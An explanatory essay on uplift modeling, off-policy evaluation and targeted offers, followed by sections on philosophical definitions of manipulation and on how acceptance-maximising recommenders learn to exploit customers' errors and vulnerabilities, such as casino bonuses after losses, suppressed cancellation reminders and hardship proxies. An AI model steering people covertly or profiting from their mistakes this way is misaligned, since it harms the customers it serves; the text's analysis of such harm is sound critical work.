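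The textbook chapter *Uplift Modeling and Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* recommends making an offer if the margin times the uplift exceeds the cost. If a sale earns €50 and a letter costs €0.50, writing to A is worthwhile, since 0.02 × €50 is €1. A €5 discount, however, goes to everyone who buys, including those who would have paid full price. The company earns an average of 0.60 × €45 = €27 from A with the discount and 0.58 × €50 = €29 without it, so the discount loses €2 even though it makes A more likely to buy. For B, the same discount gains €6.50.

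### Estimating uplift

The Portuguese bank's records can't be used to calculate uplift because they cover only customers who were phoned. To find out what the calls achieved, the bank would have needed a holdout group, meaning customers chosen at random to receive no offer or a standard one. The choice must be random because if agents ring the customers who seem keenest, those customers will buy more often than the others even if the calls have no effect.

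With a random holdout group, the average uplift is the purchase rate among customers who got the offer minus the rate in the holdout group. Small differences between the two rates are hard to distinguish from noise. Putting the uplift two standard errors above zero takes about 40 people in each group for customers like B, but about 4,800 for customers like A. The company may therefore know A's acceptance probability quite well long before it can tell whether the offer has any effect.

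Targeting requires an estimate for each profile, and there are several ways to get one:

- An S-learner trains a single model on everyone, with the offer as one more feature. It then predicts each customer's outcome with the offer switched on and off, and subtracts. If the offer matters much less than the customer's habits, the model may largely ignore it and put everyone's uplift near zero.
- A T-learner trains two models, one on customers who got the offer and one on those who didn't, and subtracts their predictions. Each model can be accurate while the difference is wrong. If the first puts A at 0.58 and the second at 0.60, two small errors have turned an uplift of +0.02 into −0.02.
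- An X-learner starts with the same two models, then uses each to fill in the missing outcome for the other group. For someone who bought after getting the offer, it subtracts the predicted chance of buying without it from 1. It trains further models on these differences. This helps when one group is much larger than the other.

A causal forest averages the results of many causal trees. An ordinary decision tree separates buyers from non-buyers, so it might first split customers by how much they spent last year. A causal tree instead separates customers whom the offer affects a lot from those whom it affects little. At the end of each branch, it compares the customers who got the offer with those who didn't to estimate the offer's effect.

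*Segment Discovery* (2024), a paper on targeting in online retail, treats these methods as the first of two stages. The second stage assigns offers to customers so that the total uplift is as large as the company's constraints allow.

### Testing a new policy on old records

A company can often use its logs to estimate how well a new policy would work before trying it on customers, provided the old system made its offers partly at random and recorded the probability of each offer. This method is called off-policy evaluation.

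Suppose an old system dealt with 1,000 customers like A and 1,000 like B. It gave each A the offer with a probability of 0.9 and each B with a probability of 0.5:

| Customers | Old system's action | Number | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | offer | 900 | 540 |
| A | no offer | 100 | 58 |
| B | offer | 500 | 100 |
| B | no offer | 500 | 25 |

That makes 723 purchases. The new policy would make the offer to every B and to no A. Only the second and third rows match this policy, with 158 purchases among 600 customers, or 26%. But this average is misleading because the matching rows contain five times as many Bs as As.

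Inverse-probability weighting corrects the imbalance. It keeps only the customers who happened to get what the new policy would have given them, and divides each one's outcome by the probability of that action:

estimated purchases = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if customer i bought and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the probability that the old system would choose the action customer i got. Each A who bought without an offer counts as 1/0.1 = 10 purchases, and each B who bought with one counts as 1/0.5 = 2. The estimate is 58 × 10 + 100 × 2 = 780 purchases, exactly the number the true probabilities imply. The new policy would lead to 57 more purchases than the old one, with 1,000 offers instead of 1,400.

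The estimate is weak because 580 of the 780 purchases are estimated from only 100 customers. If three more of those 100 had happened to buy, the estimate would have risen by 30. Its standard error is about 52, nearly as large as the gain it is meant to detect.

Doubly robust estimation reduces this noise. It begins with a model's prediction for every customer and uses the weighted records only to correct the model's errors. For a customer with features x and an action a, the score is

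μ(x, a) + (y − μ(x, a)) / p

where μ is the model's prediction. The second term applies only if the customer actually got action a. When the model predicts well, the errors are small, so multiplying them by 10 does less damage.

Neither method can correct for a missing comparison. Suppose the old system had made the offer to every A. The second row would be empty, so the weighted sum would include only the 200 purchases by Bs and give a purchase rate of 10% across all customers instead of the true 39%. A common refinement, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of customers, would give 20%, the purchase rate for Bs alone. Both calculations would run without an error message.

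To prevent this, every action needs some chance of being chosen for every kind of customer. The random picks a bandit makes while experimenting can provide this chance, if the company stores the probability of each pick.

### Retention offers and the customers most likely to leave

Companies that want to keep customers usually predict who is most likely to leave and send those people an offer. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) asked whether those are the right people to target. She worked with two companies, as described in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award*. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to its renewal notice, and a mobile company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. In both cases, one randomly chosen group got the offer and another didn't. Ascarza then used random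 forests, which average many decision trees, to estimate how much the offer changed each customer's chance of leaving.

Her article for managers, *Research* (Harvard Business Review, 2021), puts the total at more than 14,000 customers. It reports little correlation between a customer's risk of leaving and the effect of the offer. At the mobile company, customers who hadn't used the service recently were more likely to leave but responded to the credit no better than others. Heavy data users responded best. The membership organisation's gift made recent visitors more likely to renew. It made people who hadn't visited for a long time less likely to renew, perhaps because it reminded them how little they used their membership.

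Ascarza estimated that targeting the most responsive customers instead of the riskiest ones, with the same budget, would reduce churn (the share of customers who leave) by a further 5% at one company and 8% at the other. The American Marketing Association gives the gain as 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, which would be a much larger effect if the units in both accounts are correct. As Grewal (2019) notes in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, the comparison of the two targeting rules comes from simulations, which used data from experiments that randomly assigned real offers to customers.

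Some people at high risk of leaving can still be persuaded to stay. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* reports a randomised trial at a large telecommunications company, in which putting likely leavers on a list to be called reduced their churn by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2%. But the company selected only likely leavers for these calls, so we can't tell from this comparison whether calling other customers would have reduced churn more.

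Saving a customer who pays €10 a month is also worth less than saving one who pays €60. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* (Lemmens and Gupta, 2020) therefore ranks customers by the extra profit an offer should bring after its cost. Their method also penalises prediction errors more heavily when more money is at stake.

### Discounts at a newspaper

The most informative of these studies, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020), followed subscribers long enough to check some of its predictions. *The Boston Globe*, which partly funded the research, wanted to know which digital subscribers should get a discount. A discount can easily lose money. In the first experiment, it cut the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks, so giving it to someone who would have stayed anyway cost the newspaper about $15.50.

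That experiment, in August 2018, covered about 45,000 subscribers, of whom 806 got the discount. Assignment was random, and everyone had some chance of getting the discount, but people with a higher predicted risk of leaving had a higher chance.

The newspaper cared about revenue over three years but didn't want to wait that long to measure it. Yang and colleagues used older records to learn how what subscribers paid and read in their first six months was related to later revenue, and predicted three-year revenue from that. They then used doubly robust scores to choose a policy that would give the discount to 21% of subscribers. Compared with giving it to nobody, the policy would raise revenue by an estimated $40 per subscriber over three years (95% confidence interval $10 to $75).

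The policy gave the discount to many of the subscribers who were most likely to leave, but at an even higher rate to some who were very unlikely to leave. It also favoured newer subscribers and those who read a moderate amount of sport.

In July 2019, a second experiment covered about 95,000 subscribers and tried six treatments: a thank-you email, a $20 gift card and four discounts of different sizes and lengths. Of these subscribers, 5,688 received a treatment. The best policy estimated from the results gave 23% of subscribers nothing, sent 25% only the thank-you email, and gave nearly everyone else one of the two smallest discounts. It rarely used the gift card or the larger discounts. The estimated gain was $30 per subscriber over three years, with an interval from $12 to $50.

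Both gains are projections. To check the method, Yang and colleagues later learned another policy from 18 months of actual revenue in the first experiment. The policy based on six months of data earned $8 less per subscriber than the 18-month policy, with an interval from $24 less to $5 more, so using the shorter period may have reduced revenue little or not at all. The two policies matched for 72% of subscribers.

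Policies chosen directly to maximise revenue over the first one to six months worked worse, and did not detectably beat giving no discounts at all. Even the prediction method failed when it used only the first month's data, presumably because the discount lasted eight weeks and nobody had yet reacted to the price going back up.

### Catalogues by post

Mail-order companies had to choose whom to contact long before recommender systems existed, because each printed catalogue costs money. Hitsch, Misra and Zhang (2024), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Optimal Targeting Policy Evaluation*, studied a company that had mailed catalogues to a random selection of its customers in 2015. They used this experiment to build many targeting policies and estimated the profit of each by inverse-probability weighting. They then repeated the evaluation with a campaign from a year later.

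Every policy earned more than mailing everyone or no one. Methods that estimate uplift directly, such as causal forests, earned substantially more than methods that predict spending with and without a catalogue and take the difference. They usually kept this advantage a year later.

One of the direct methods compares each customer with the most similar customers who got a catalogue and the most similar who didn't. In the full 2015 data, it was most accurate when it averaged over more than 2,000 people on each side, which shows how noisy the data are. A "personalised" uplift estimate may therefore describe a fairly large group of customers rather than an individual.

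An early version of the study also compared uplift methods with a sophisticated traditional model, which predicts how much customers will spend and ignores what they would spend without a catalogue. This model often earned more than the indirect uplift methods. Uplift is the right thing to estimate, but a company can lose money if it replaces a good prediction of purchases with a poor estimate of uplift. This fits the arithmetic above, in which two small errors reversed the sign for customer A.

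### What customer profiles miss

In field experiments with nearly half a million customers, Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) found that about two-thirds of the variation in the effects of offers came from differences between customers that the recorded data did not capture. Two people with identical profiles can therefore respond very differently, and a better algorithm can't predict the difference from those profiles alone. A company can learn more from how each person responded to earlier offers, but customers became less responsive with each contact and recovered slowly.

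Ebbes and colleagues tested a targeting policy on held-out data. It raised revenue on average, by more than 10% in some settings, while contacting far fewer people. Like most of the evaluations above, this one used past records.

The definition of uplift also assumes that an offer affects only the person who gets it. In an experiment with nearly 6,000 customers of a mobile company, Ascarza, Ebbes and colleagues (2017) found that the friends of targeted customers used their phones more and became less likely to leave, although the company had offered them nothing. Estimating uplift separately for each customer misses this gain. The estimate can also be too low if some of those friends are in the holdout group, because the campaign has then changed the behaviour of the customers used to measure what happens without it.

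### Offers that affect one another

Two offers made together can also affect each other. Most systems choose upsells, such as a large coffee instead of a small one, separately from cross-sells, such as an added cake. *StoBasket* proposes a method for choosing them jointly.

An invented example in the paper shows how this can go wrong. A shopper has burger patties in the basket. The shop could suggest a different brand of patties, which shoppers accept half the time, but each acceptance loses the shop $2 of margin, so the suggestion loses $1 on average. It could also suggest cheddar, which has a margin of $10. Only 2% of shoppers take the cheddar, so the suggestion brings in $0.20 on average but costs $0.50 to display. Each suggestion loses money by itself, but if 80% of the people who switch patties also take the cheddar, the two together earn $2.60 on average. A system that adds one profitable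 offer at a time would never find this pair.

How much this matters in real shops is unknown. The baskets come from five public datasets, but the customers' reactions to offers are simulated because none of the datasets records which offers people saw and refused. In these simulations, choosing jointly instead of separately added about 10% of the attainable margin on offers with data from the grocery service Instacart, and less than 1% in the other four markets. For Instacart, the gain was roughly 5 cents per basket, out of an attainable margin of about 47 cents.

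One piece of evidence in the paper does come from real behaviour. In 454,265 randomly arranged displays of fashion items, each neighbouring item from the same broad category lowered an item's chance of being clicked by 12%. So showing one product can change how people respond to another, at least for clicks on fashion items.

The paper's "incremental" margin is also different from uplift. It compares the final basket with the basket at the moment of the offer, so it counts the whole sale as a gain from the offer even if the shopper was about to pick up cheddar anyway. The field test that *StoBasket* recommends would correct this, because it includes a small group of shoppers who see no offer. The test would also show some shoppers random offers. This would help a shop that rarely displays premium products next to things that go with them, because it has little data on how customers would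 respond and could easily mistake the lack of data for a lack of interest.

### Whether the change was good for the customer

Uplift measures whether an offer changed what someone did. A subscription that a reader enjoys for years raises it as much as one that the reader regrets within a week. Suppose B's offer is a loan, and 150 people in every 1,000 borrow because of it. Some of them may have needed the money and not known that they could get it so cheaply. Others may have misread the interest rate, and people who are easily persuaded by an offer may also be easily misled by it. The company's data records both groups the same way, with a 1 for borrowing where there would have been a 0 without the offer.

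Sometimes the person would probably welcome the change. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) applies the same methods to an experiment in which more than 53,000 college students were randomly assigned either to get reminders to renew their financial aid applications or to get none. A student who renews because of a reminder may keep money they would otherwise have lost. But we think the student would welcome this because we know what financial aid is for; the formula would be the same if the messages had advertised a credit card.

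An offer can also have negative uplift for the company even though it helps customers. In *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016) studied a campaign that encouraged customers to switch to whichever plan would cost them least. The company expected people on a suitable plan to stay longer. Over the next three months, 10% of those who got a recommendation left, compared with 6% of those who didn't. The data supported two explanations, that the message disrupted the habit that had kept some customers with the company and that it drew their attention to how they had been using their plan. A system that maximised uplift in retention would learn to stop telling these customers about cheaper plans.

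## When does a targeted offer become manipulation?

An offer can change what a customer does without manipulating them. If a bank tells someone about a cheaper loan and they switch to it, most people would call that useful. Other offers are harder to judge:

- A phone company proposes a larger data plan to a customer who keeps exceeding their limit.
- A streaming service shows a discount only to subscribers who are about to cancel.
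- A lender offers a customer a loan on the day their account runs empty.
- An online casino sends a gambler a bonus just after a heavy loss.

An offer recommender could learn to make all four offers, because each reaches people when they may be especially likely to accept. Whether the offers count as manipulation depends on the definition. Philosophers and lawyers disagree mostly about whether manipulation has to be hidden and whether anybody has to intend it.

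### Hidden influence

The most influential definition of manipulation is hidden influence on another person's decisions. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) explains it by contrast with persuasion and coercion. A car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late can persuade them by arguing that shoppers stay out later in summer, or by offering overtime pay. She can coerce them by threatening their jobs, which leaves them only one acceptable option. Either way, the team members know what she is doing and make up their own minds. A manipulator interferes with a decision in a way the other person doesn't notice or understand.

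Deception means causing someone to believe something false. If the manager threatens to fire people but has no power to do so, she deceives them. Susser and colleagues regard nearly all deception as manipulation, but a manipulator can also use the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tells another person about recent crashes to keep them off a plane.

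Susser and colleagues test their definition on a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one case, friends parade fine martinis in front of this person, who gives in. Susser and colleagues argue that this isn't manipulation, because the drinker knew what the friends were trying to do and could take it into account. In another case, friends secretly plan to keep the drinker sober, and post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will see them. Under the definition, this is manipulation, even though it leads to a better decision.

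Proving that a company manipulated a particular person is hard, because it requires knowing how the influence affected their decision. Susser and colleagues therefore focus on "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Such practices are hidden, exploit weaknesses in how people decide, and target particular people. Of these features, only being hidden is strictly necessary, but closer targeting makes a practice more worrying. Their clearest example comes from an Australian newspaper's 2017 report on a leaked Facebook document, which allegedly described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 when they felt vulnerable. Facebook called the report misleading and denied offering such targeting.

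### Leading people astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers that a manipulator can move, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that matter for the decision at hand. Desires should fit what the person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. For Noggle, to manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting, whether or not the attempt is secret.

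On this account, open temptation is manipulation. One of Noggle's examples is Satan reminding the fasting Christ that he is hungry and could turn stones into bread. By the same reasoning, the friends with the martinis are manipulators if they think the drinker ought to abstain. But describing starving children vividly, so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves, is not manipulation, even though the appeal works through emotion.

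The ideal setting is whatever the person doing the influencing believes it to be. Noggle chose this standard to match lying, since someone who sincerely says that the earth is flat is mistaken but isn't lying. He accepts that a sincere advertiser doesn't manipulate either, though the advertising may be morally wrong for other reasons. Two companies could therefore send identical messages while only one manipulates its customers. This makes the definition hard to enforce, and Noggle favours encouraging people to examine their own motives over blaming or punishing others.

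Nagging is a problem for both definitions. Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) points out that people commonly call nagging manipulative although it hides nothing and needn't create a false belief. In a 2025 version of his theory, Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and counts acting against one's own better judgement as a mistake. This would cover a subscriber who has good reason to cancel but gives in to a persistent call-centre agent. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work, and thinks cases are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble the clearest ones.

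### Companies, data and software

These definitions mostly grew out of thinking about how one person treats another, but a company with records on millions of customers can look for weaknesses on a much larger scale. In 1999 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar coined the term "market manipulation" for companies' exploitation of consumers' cognitive limits. The standard example is a price of $9.99, which people see as closer to $9 than to $10. Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, argues that this theory needs updating, mainly because companies that study their customers through technology can go beyond biases nearly everyone shares and find, or even trigger, the weaknesses of a particular person.

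Susser and colleagues describe one of Calo's examples, "disclosure ratcheting", in which a company nudges people into revealing more about themselves than they meant to, then uses the information to improve its next nudges. Calo becomes concerned about personalised persuasion only when the company's interests diverge from the customer's.

Exploitation means profiting from someone's weakness or mistake at their expense. It often accompanies manipulation, but either can occur alone. A lender who openly charges a desperate borrower a ruinous rate exploits the borrower without manipulating them. The friends who posted the articles about calories manipulated the drinker but didn't profit at his or her expense.

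Carroll and colleagues consider AI systems that might manipulate people although their designers never meant them to. They analyse such cases using four concepts:

- **Incentive:** the system gets more reward if it changes what people do, believe or want.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as though it were reasoning or planning about how its actions affect its objective.
- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
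- **Harm:** people end up worse off than they would have been without the system's action.

An offer recommender that earns a reward for each sale nearly always has an incentive to influence customers, so the incentive alone is weak evidence of manipulation. Harm has the same form as uplift, with the customer's welfare as the outcome instead of the sale, but it is much harder to measure, partly because people disagree about what makes someone better off. Carroll and colleagues don't combine the four concepts into a final definition. They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, but can't say in general what a person has to be unaware of. It might be how the system makes decisions, how its designers trained it, or that it exists at all.

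### The four offers

The data upgrade can simply be relevant, meaning it suits something the customer has reason to want. Suppose the customer pays €20 a month for the plan and an average of €9 in extra charges. A larger plan at €25 would save them €4 a month. The customer can easily guess why the offer came, and if the company states the costs honestly, the offer is not manipulative on any of these accounts. Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, sees this as the ordinary benefit of targeting, which helps companies reach the people most likely to be interested.

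Now suppose that the only extra charge was €30 during a holiday in August. The larger plan would cost €60 more over the year and save €30. If the company knows this and writes "You keep running out of data", it deceives the customer. If it writes only "You ran out of data in August", the message is true, but on Noggle's account the company still manipulates the customer, because it draws attention to a month it knows is unrepresentative.

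The discount for people about to cancel is price discrimination, or charging customers different prices for the same thing. To those who receive it, the discount is an open incentive, like the manager's overtime pay. The offer becomes deceptive if the service adds a false deadline. Dickinson describes websites that present a permanent price as a limited-time sale, sometimes with a fake countdown.

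The subscribers who never see the discount have more to complain about, since they pay more for the same service. If they ask for the best price and an agent quotes the full price, the company has deceived them. If the company merely doesn't mention the discount, it is less clear whether it has manipulated them. Noggle counts deliberately leaving out relevant information as manipulation when the aim is to mislead, as when a charity doesn't mention how much of its income goes on salaries and other overheads. Susser and colleagues would ask whether the silence defeats an assumption on which people normally rely. It may not, because many subscribers know that threatening to leave can produce a better price. The practice may still be unfair to loyal customers even if it isn't manipulative.

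The loan closely resembles a case discussed by Susser and colleagues, in which Uber sent messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" to drivers who were about to stop work. They don't consider these messages manipulative, because the pressure was open and hardly targeted, but they say they would worry if Uber secretly timed them to when drivers had bills to pay. A lender that waits for an account to run empty does much the same. The lender could make the influence less hidden by writing "We are contacting you because your balance is below €50", but the customer would be just as short of money.

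Whether the loan does harm depends on what would have happened without it. If it costs €10 and saves the customer a €30 overdraft fee, they are €20 better off. If their wages arrive the next morning and no fee is due, they have lost €10. On Noggle's account, a lender manipulates the customer if it expects them to panic and forget about the wages, but not if it sincerely thinks the loan will help, even if the loan turns out badly. Making the offer is not coercion unless the lender has removed the customer's other acceptable options.

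The accounts disagree most about the casino bonus. The gambler knows that the casino wants them to keep playing, so the bonus resembles the parade of martinis. On Noggle's account, the bonus is manipulative if the casino thinks the gambler has good reason to stop. Susser and colleagues say that someone who gives in to an open temptation has simply acted for bad reasons if they could have resisted, and has been coerced if they couldn't. It seems odd to say that the casino coerces a gambler with an addiction, because it leaves every option open and relies on the gambler's lack of self-control.

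But even if the gambler can see the bonus, they may take it for a general promotion and not know that software sent it because of the loss. Susser and colleagues object to the alleged Facebook practice for a similar reason, because few teenagers would have known why they were seeing a particular advertisement at that moment. By contrast, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a recent paper on chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user, and the casino's objective isn't hidden.

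The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has raised the same difficulty about cigarette packets, asking whether a graphic health warning must also explain the psychology that makes it work. Susser and colleagues say no, because people can roughly guess why the warning is there. But if smokers later learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warning so that they would switch to drink, they would rightly feel manipulated. This reply is awkward when applied to the casino. Regular gamblers may have noticed that bonuses follow losses, while newcomers have not, so the same message would manipulate only the newcomers, even though the regulars may lose the most. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a sensible middle position. It treats covertness as a good sign of manipulation but cautions that relying on it can backfire.

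### Does all marketing manipulate?

One objection is that all marketing exploits psychology. Shops play pleasant music, celebrities endorse perfume, and prices are set at $9.99 instead of $10. If this is manipulation, then most commerce is manipulative, and the word no longer identifies anything especially bad. Some critics have accepted that most advertising is manipulative. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared its targets to people "assailed by demons" that gave them passions for silk shirts and kitchenware. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates people, and Michael Phillips argued in 1997, from a large body of evidence, that critics vastly overestimate its power.

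Dickinson makes a legal version of the objection. A ban on manipulation that goes beyond deception may also forbid truthful but unusually persuasive offers, if regulators think consumers would be better off declining them. (The European Commission has drawn its own line between persuasion and manipulation, to which the section on European law returns.)

The objection works against very broad definitions. Carroll and colleagues mention proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. A program that arranges maths exercises to help students learn would then be manipulating them. But Noggle and Susser and colleagues don't condemn every use of psychology. Noggle allows emotional appeals that help people notice what matters. Susser and colleagues allow open influences, and are less worried about tactics aimed at everybody. Any customer can learn to recognise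 the trick when a shop prices everything at $9.99, but a customer can hardly guard against a shop that finds out when they are too tired to compare prices and sends its offers then.

A related defence is that companies have to show their offers in some order, so they can't avoid influencing people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded subway train. That doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

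This leaves many offers in between, and Dickinson's worry about who decides what is good for consumers applies to them. *Manipulation, Privacy, and Choice* avoids part of this problem by basing extra safeguards on the loss of choice instead of harm to consumers. It would impose them on companies in a position to manipulate, so nobody would have to identify each manipulative offer. Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation and argues that it needs only an approximate definition of the worst forms.

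### Can software manipulate without intending to?

Another objection is that an optimiser can't manipulate anyone because it has no intentions. Noggle's 1996 definition requires an intention to lead someone astray, and Susser and colleagues require that somebody mean the influence to be hidden. A contextual bandit that sends bonuses after losses has only estimates and a rule for choosing. Its engineers may never have thought about losses, because the system can learn this timing by itself, as the next section explains. On a strict reading of these definitions, nobody has manipulated a gambler who is tempted by a well-timed bonus and loses money.

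Some philosophers accept this and say that software exerts only "manipulation-like" influence. Others relax the requirement. Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate by pursuing what they want while being reckless about how they get it. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them reasons to do what the influencer wants. This definition fits a recommender with a reward of 1 for every sale quite well, since the reward is the same whether the customer understood or misread the offer.

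Carroll and colleagues keep the idea of intent but define it so that it doesn't require a mind. Under one approach they describe, from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner, a system intends an action, roughly, if it took that action, could have done something else, and had no alternative with a higher expected value for its objective. Under another, from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, the test is whether the system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If the bandit stopped sending bonuses after losses once gamblers stopped accepting them, it had been sending them because they worked. A bonus sent as one of the bandit's random experiments doesn't pass this test, because the bandit would have sent it anyway.

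The test can show that a system systematically pursues sales, but somebody still has to find out whether it gets them by exploiting people. A bandit that offers useful data upgrades passes as easily as one that sends bonuses after losses. A model that no longer learns can't adapt to gamblers' behaviour, so applying the test would mean examining how the company trains and replaces it. There is also no agreed way to measure intent in a complicated model.

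Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for their systems even if software can have intentions in this sense. A company is likewise responsible for its system whichever definition of intent is right. If a casino manager sees a report showing that bonuses work best in the hour after a heavy loss, and leaves the system running, the manager has knowingly chosen the practice. If nobody at the casino has looked, one can still ask whether a reasonable person would have checked.

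## Why would a system told only to raise acceptance find people's weaknesses?

A casino's offer recommender can learn to send bonuses after heavy losses even if nobody has told it that losing makes people reckless. It only has to try bonuses at different times and repeat whatever gamblers accept. The same process finds both offers that customers want and offers that they misjudge, because customers accept both kinds.

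### Value and error

Let v be what an offer is really worth to a customer and p its price. Let m be the consumer error, the gap between what the customer believes the offer is worth and what it turns out to be worth to them. The customer buys if

v + m ≥ p

Suppose a company can propose one of two offers at €8:

| Offer | True value v | Consumer error m | Apparent gain v + m − p | True gain v − p |
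|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | €9 | €0 | €1 | €1 |
| Y | €5 | €6 | €3 | −€3 |

Y could be phone insurance that doesn't cover the most common kinds of damage.

With these figures, the customer would accept either offer. In practice, moods and circumstances vary, so a larger apparent gain makes acceptance more likely but not certain. If we use the apparent gain as the score in the logistic formula, the probability of acceptance is 73% for X and 95% for Y. A system that maximises acceptance picks Y, and the customer loses €3.

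More sales data would not correct this, nor would measuring uplift, because acceptance depends only on the sum of v and m. An offer worth €11 that customers judge perfectly would produce the same records as Y. To tell the two apart, the company needs some other measurement, such as how many people return the product, use it or would buy it again.

If the company can also set the price, it can profit more from customers' errors. This customer would pay up to €9 for X and €11 for Y. If the company charges €11 for Y, the customer loses €6, the full amount by which they overestimated its value.

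People can also undervalue a product. If a pension plan is worth €12 to someone who thinks it is worth €7, they refuse it at €8, and the system learns to stop offering it.

### Choosing the best-looking offer

Even if customers overrate products as often as they underrate them, the product that looks best to them out of many is probably one they overrate. Economists call this the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item.

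Suppose a company has ten offers priced at €8 each. Their true values to a customer average €6, with a standard deviation of €1. The customer's errors in judging those values average zero, with a standard deviation of €3, and are independent of the true values. If both follow a normal distribution, the offer that looks best to the customer appears to be worth about €10.87 on average but is worth €6.49. A customer who buys it for €8 therefore expects to gain €2.87 but loses €1.51 on average.

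If the two standard deviations are swapped, so that true values vary by €3 and errors by €1, the best-looking offer still appears to be worth €10.87, but it is really worth €10.38, and the customer gains €2.38. The same rule therefore helps customers when offers differ mainly in real value and hurts them when offers differ mainly in how badly people misjudge them. Someone who buys the same coffee every week probably judges it well, but insurance, loans and long contracts are harder to judge.

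A wider choice doesn't always increase the loss. In the first example, the best-looking of 100 offers is really worth €6.79, slightly more than the best-looking of ten, although the customer's disappointment is much greater. The loss does grow if bad products are so easy to overrate that each €1 drop in true value comes with more than €1 of extra error, because the best-looking offers are then the worst on average.

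An offer recommender also chooses whom to approach and when. A product that most people judge correctly may still appeal to a few who misread its terms, or to many people late at night. Because the system can choose among millions of combinations of customer, offer and time, it can find many more errors in customers' judgement.

### When customers forget to cancel

A system that maximises lifetime value can also profit from customers who have stopped paying attention. Suppose a streaming company can offer either an ordinary plan at €8 a month or a free trial that turns into the same plan unless the customer cancels. One person in five accepts whichever offer they receive. Those who take the ordinary plan use it for six months and pay €48. Those who take the trial lose interest when it ends but forget to cancel. After each monthly payment of €8, one in ten of those still subscribed notices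 the charge and leaves, so these customers pay €80 on average.

The trial customers pay for ten months on average, a total of €80, and get nothing for it. The two proposals have the same acceptance probability, but the trial has a higher lifetime value, at €16 per person approached compared with €9.60.

If a reminder raised the monthly chance of noticing to one in two, the average payment would fall to €16 and the trial's value would fall to €3.20 per person approached. If the system also decides which messages to send, it will learn not to send the reminder.

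### Ordinary data as a guide to weakness

A vulnerability is a lasting or temporary condition, such as an addiction, a bereavement or a shortage of money, that makes a person easier to lead into a harmful purchase. Companies rarely record such conditions, but they often record behaviour associated with them.

Suppose 10% of a bank's customers are desperately short of money this week. Of these, 60% check their balance more than five times a day, compared with 10% of everyone else. Customers who are short of money accept a loan offer 30% of the time, and others 5% of the time. The bank knows only how often people check their balance:

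| Customers | Share of all customers | Short of money | Accept the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check often | 15% | 40% | 15% |
| Check less often | 85% | 5% | 6% |

A system that maximises acceptance offers the loan to people who check often. It approaches 15% of customers and reaches 60% of those who are short of money, although no field in the profile records hardship. Deleting income from the data would not change who gets the offer, because the system never used it. A real system combines dozens of features, so its engineers may not recognise what the combination measures.

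The pattern doesn't prove exploitation, since a cheap loan may save some of these people an overdraft fee, but the system would make the same offer if the loan were ruinous.

In *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), AI agents shopped for consumers whom the researchers had described in words, without dollar amounts. The agents' behaviour still revealed how much each consumer would pay. A seller who reads the conversation could use this to set the price without seeing the consumer's income or browsing history.

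### When a company knows who makes mistakes

*Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) compares a company that learns what its customers want with one that learns which customers make mistakes. In its introductory example, a bank charges one fee for the account and another for each dollar of overdraft, up to $2. Accounts and overdrafts cost the bank nothing to provide. At any given overdraft fee, some customers overdraw by $2 more than the rest.

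If these customers overdraw more because they value the convenience, they will pay extra for an account with free overdrafts. A monopoly bank that can identify them therefore drops its overdraft fee and charges them a higher account fee. Everyone then makes all the overdrafts that are worth making.

Now suppose the extra $2 is a mistake, such as a badly timed bill payment. Naive customers don't expect to make it, so they won't pay more for the account, and the bank can profit from the mistake only through the overdraft fee. But raising that fee discourages useful overdrafts, so the bank has to lower the account fee to keep people interested. If the bank can't tell customers apart, its best overdraft fee is 2α dollars, where α is the share of naive customers. If it can, it charges naive customers $2 and careful ones nothing.

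With a quarter of customers naive, the model gives these results:

| Market | Offers | Careful customer's gain | Naive customer's gain | Bank's profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bank | same for all | $0 | −$1.00 | $5.13 |
| One bank | tailored | $0 | −$4.00 | $5.50 |
| Perfect competition | same for all | $5.13 | $4.13 | $0 |
| Perfect competition | tailored | $5.00 | $3.00 | $0 |

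When a monopoly tailors its offers, naive customers lose another $3 each, or 75 cents averaged over all customers. The bank gains only half of that. The other half is waste, because the high fee stops naive customers from making useful overdrafts.

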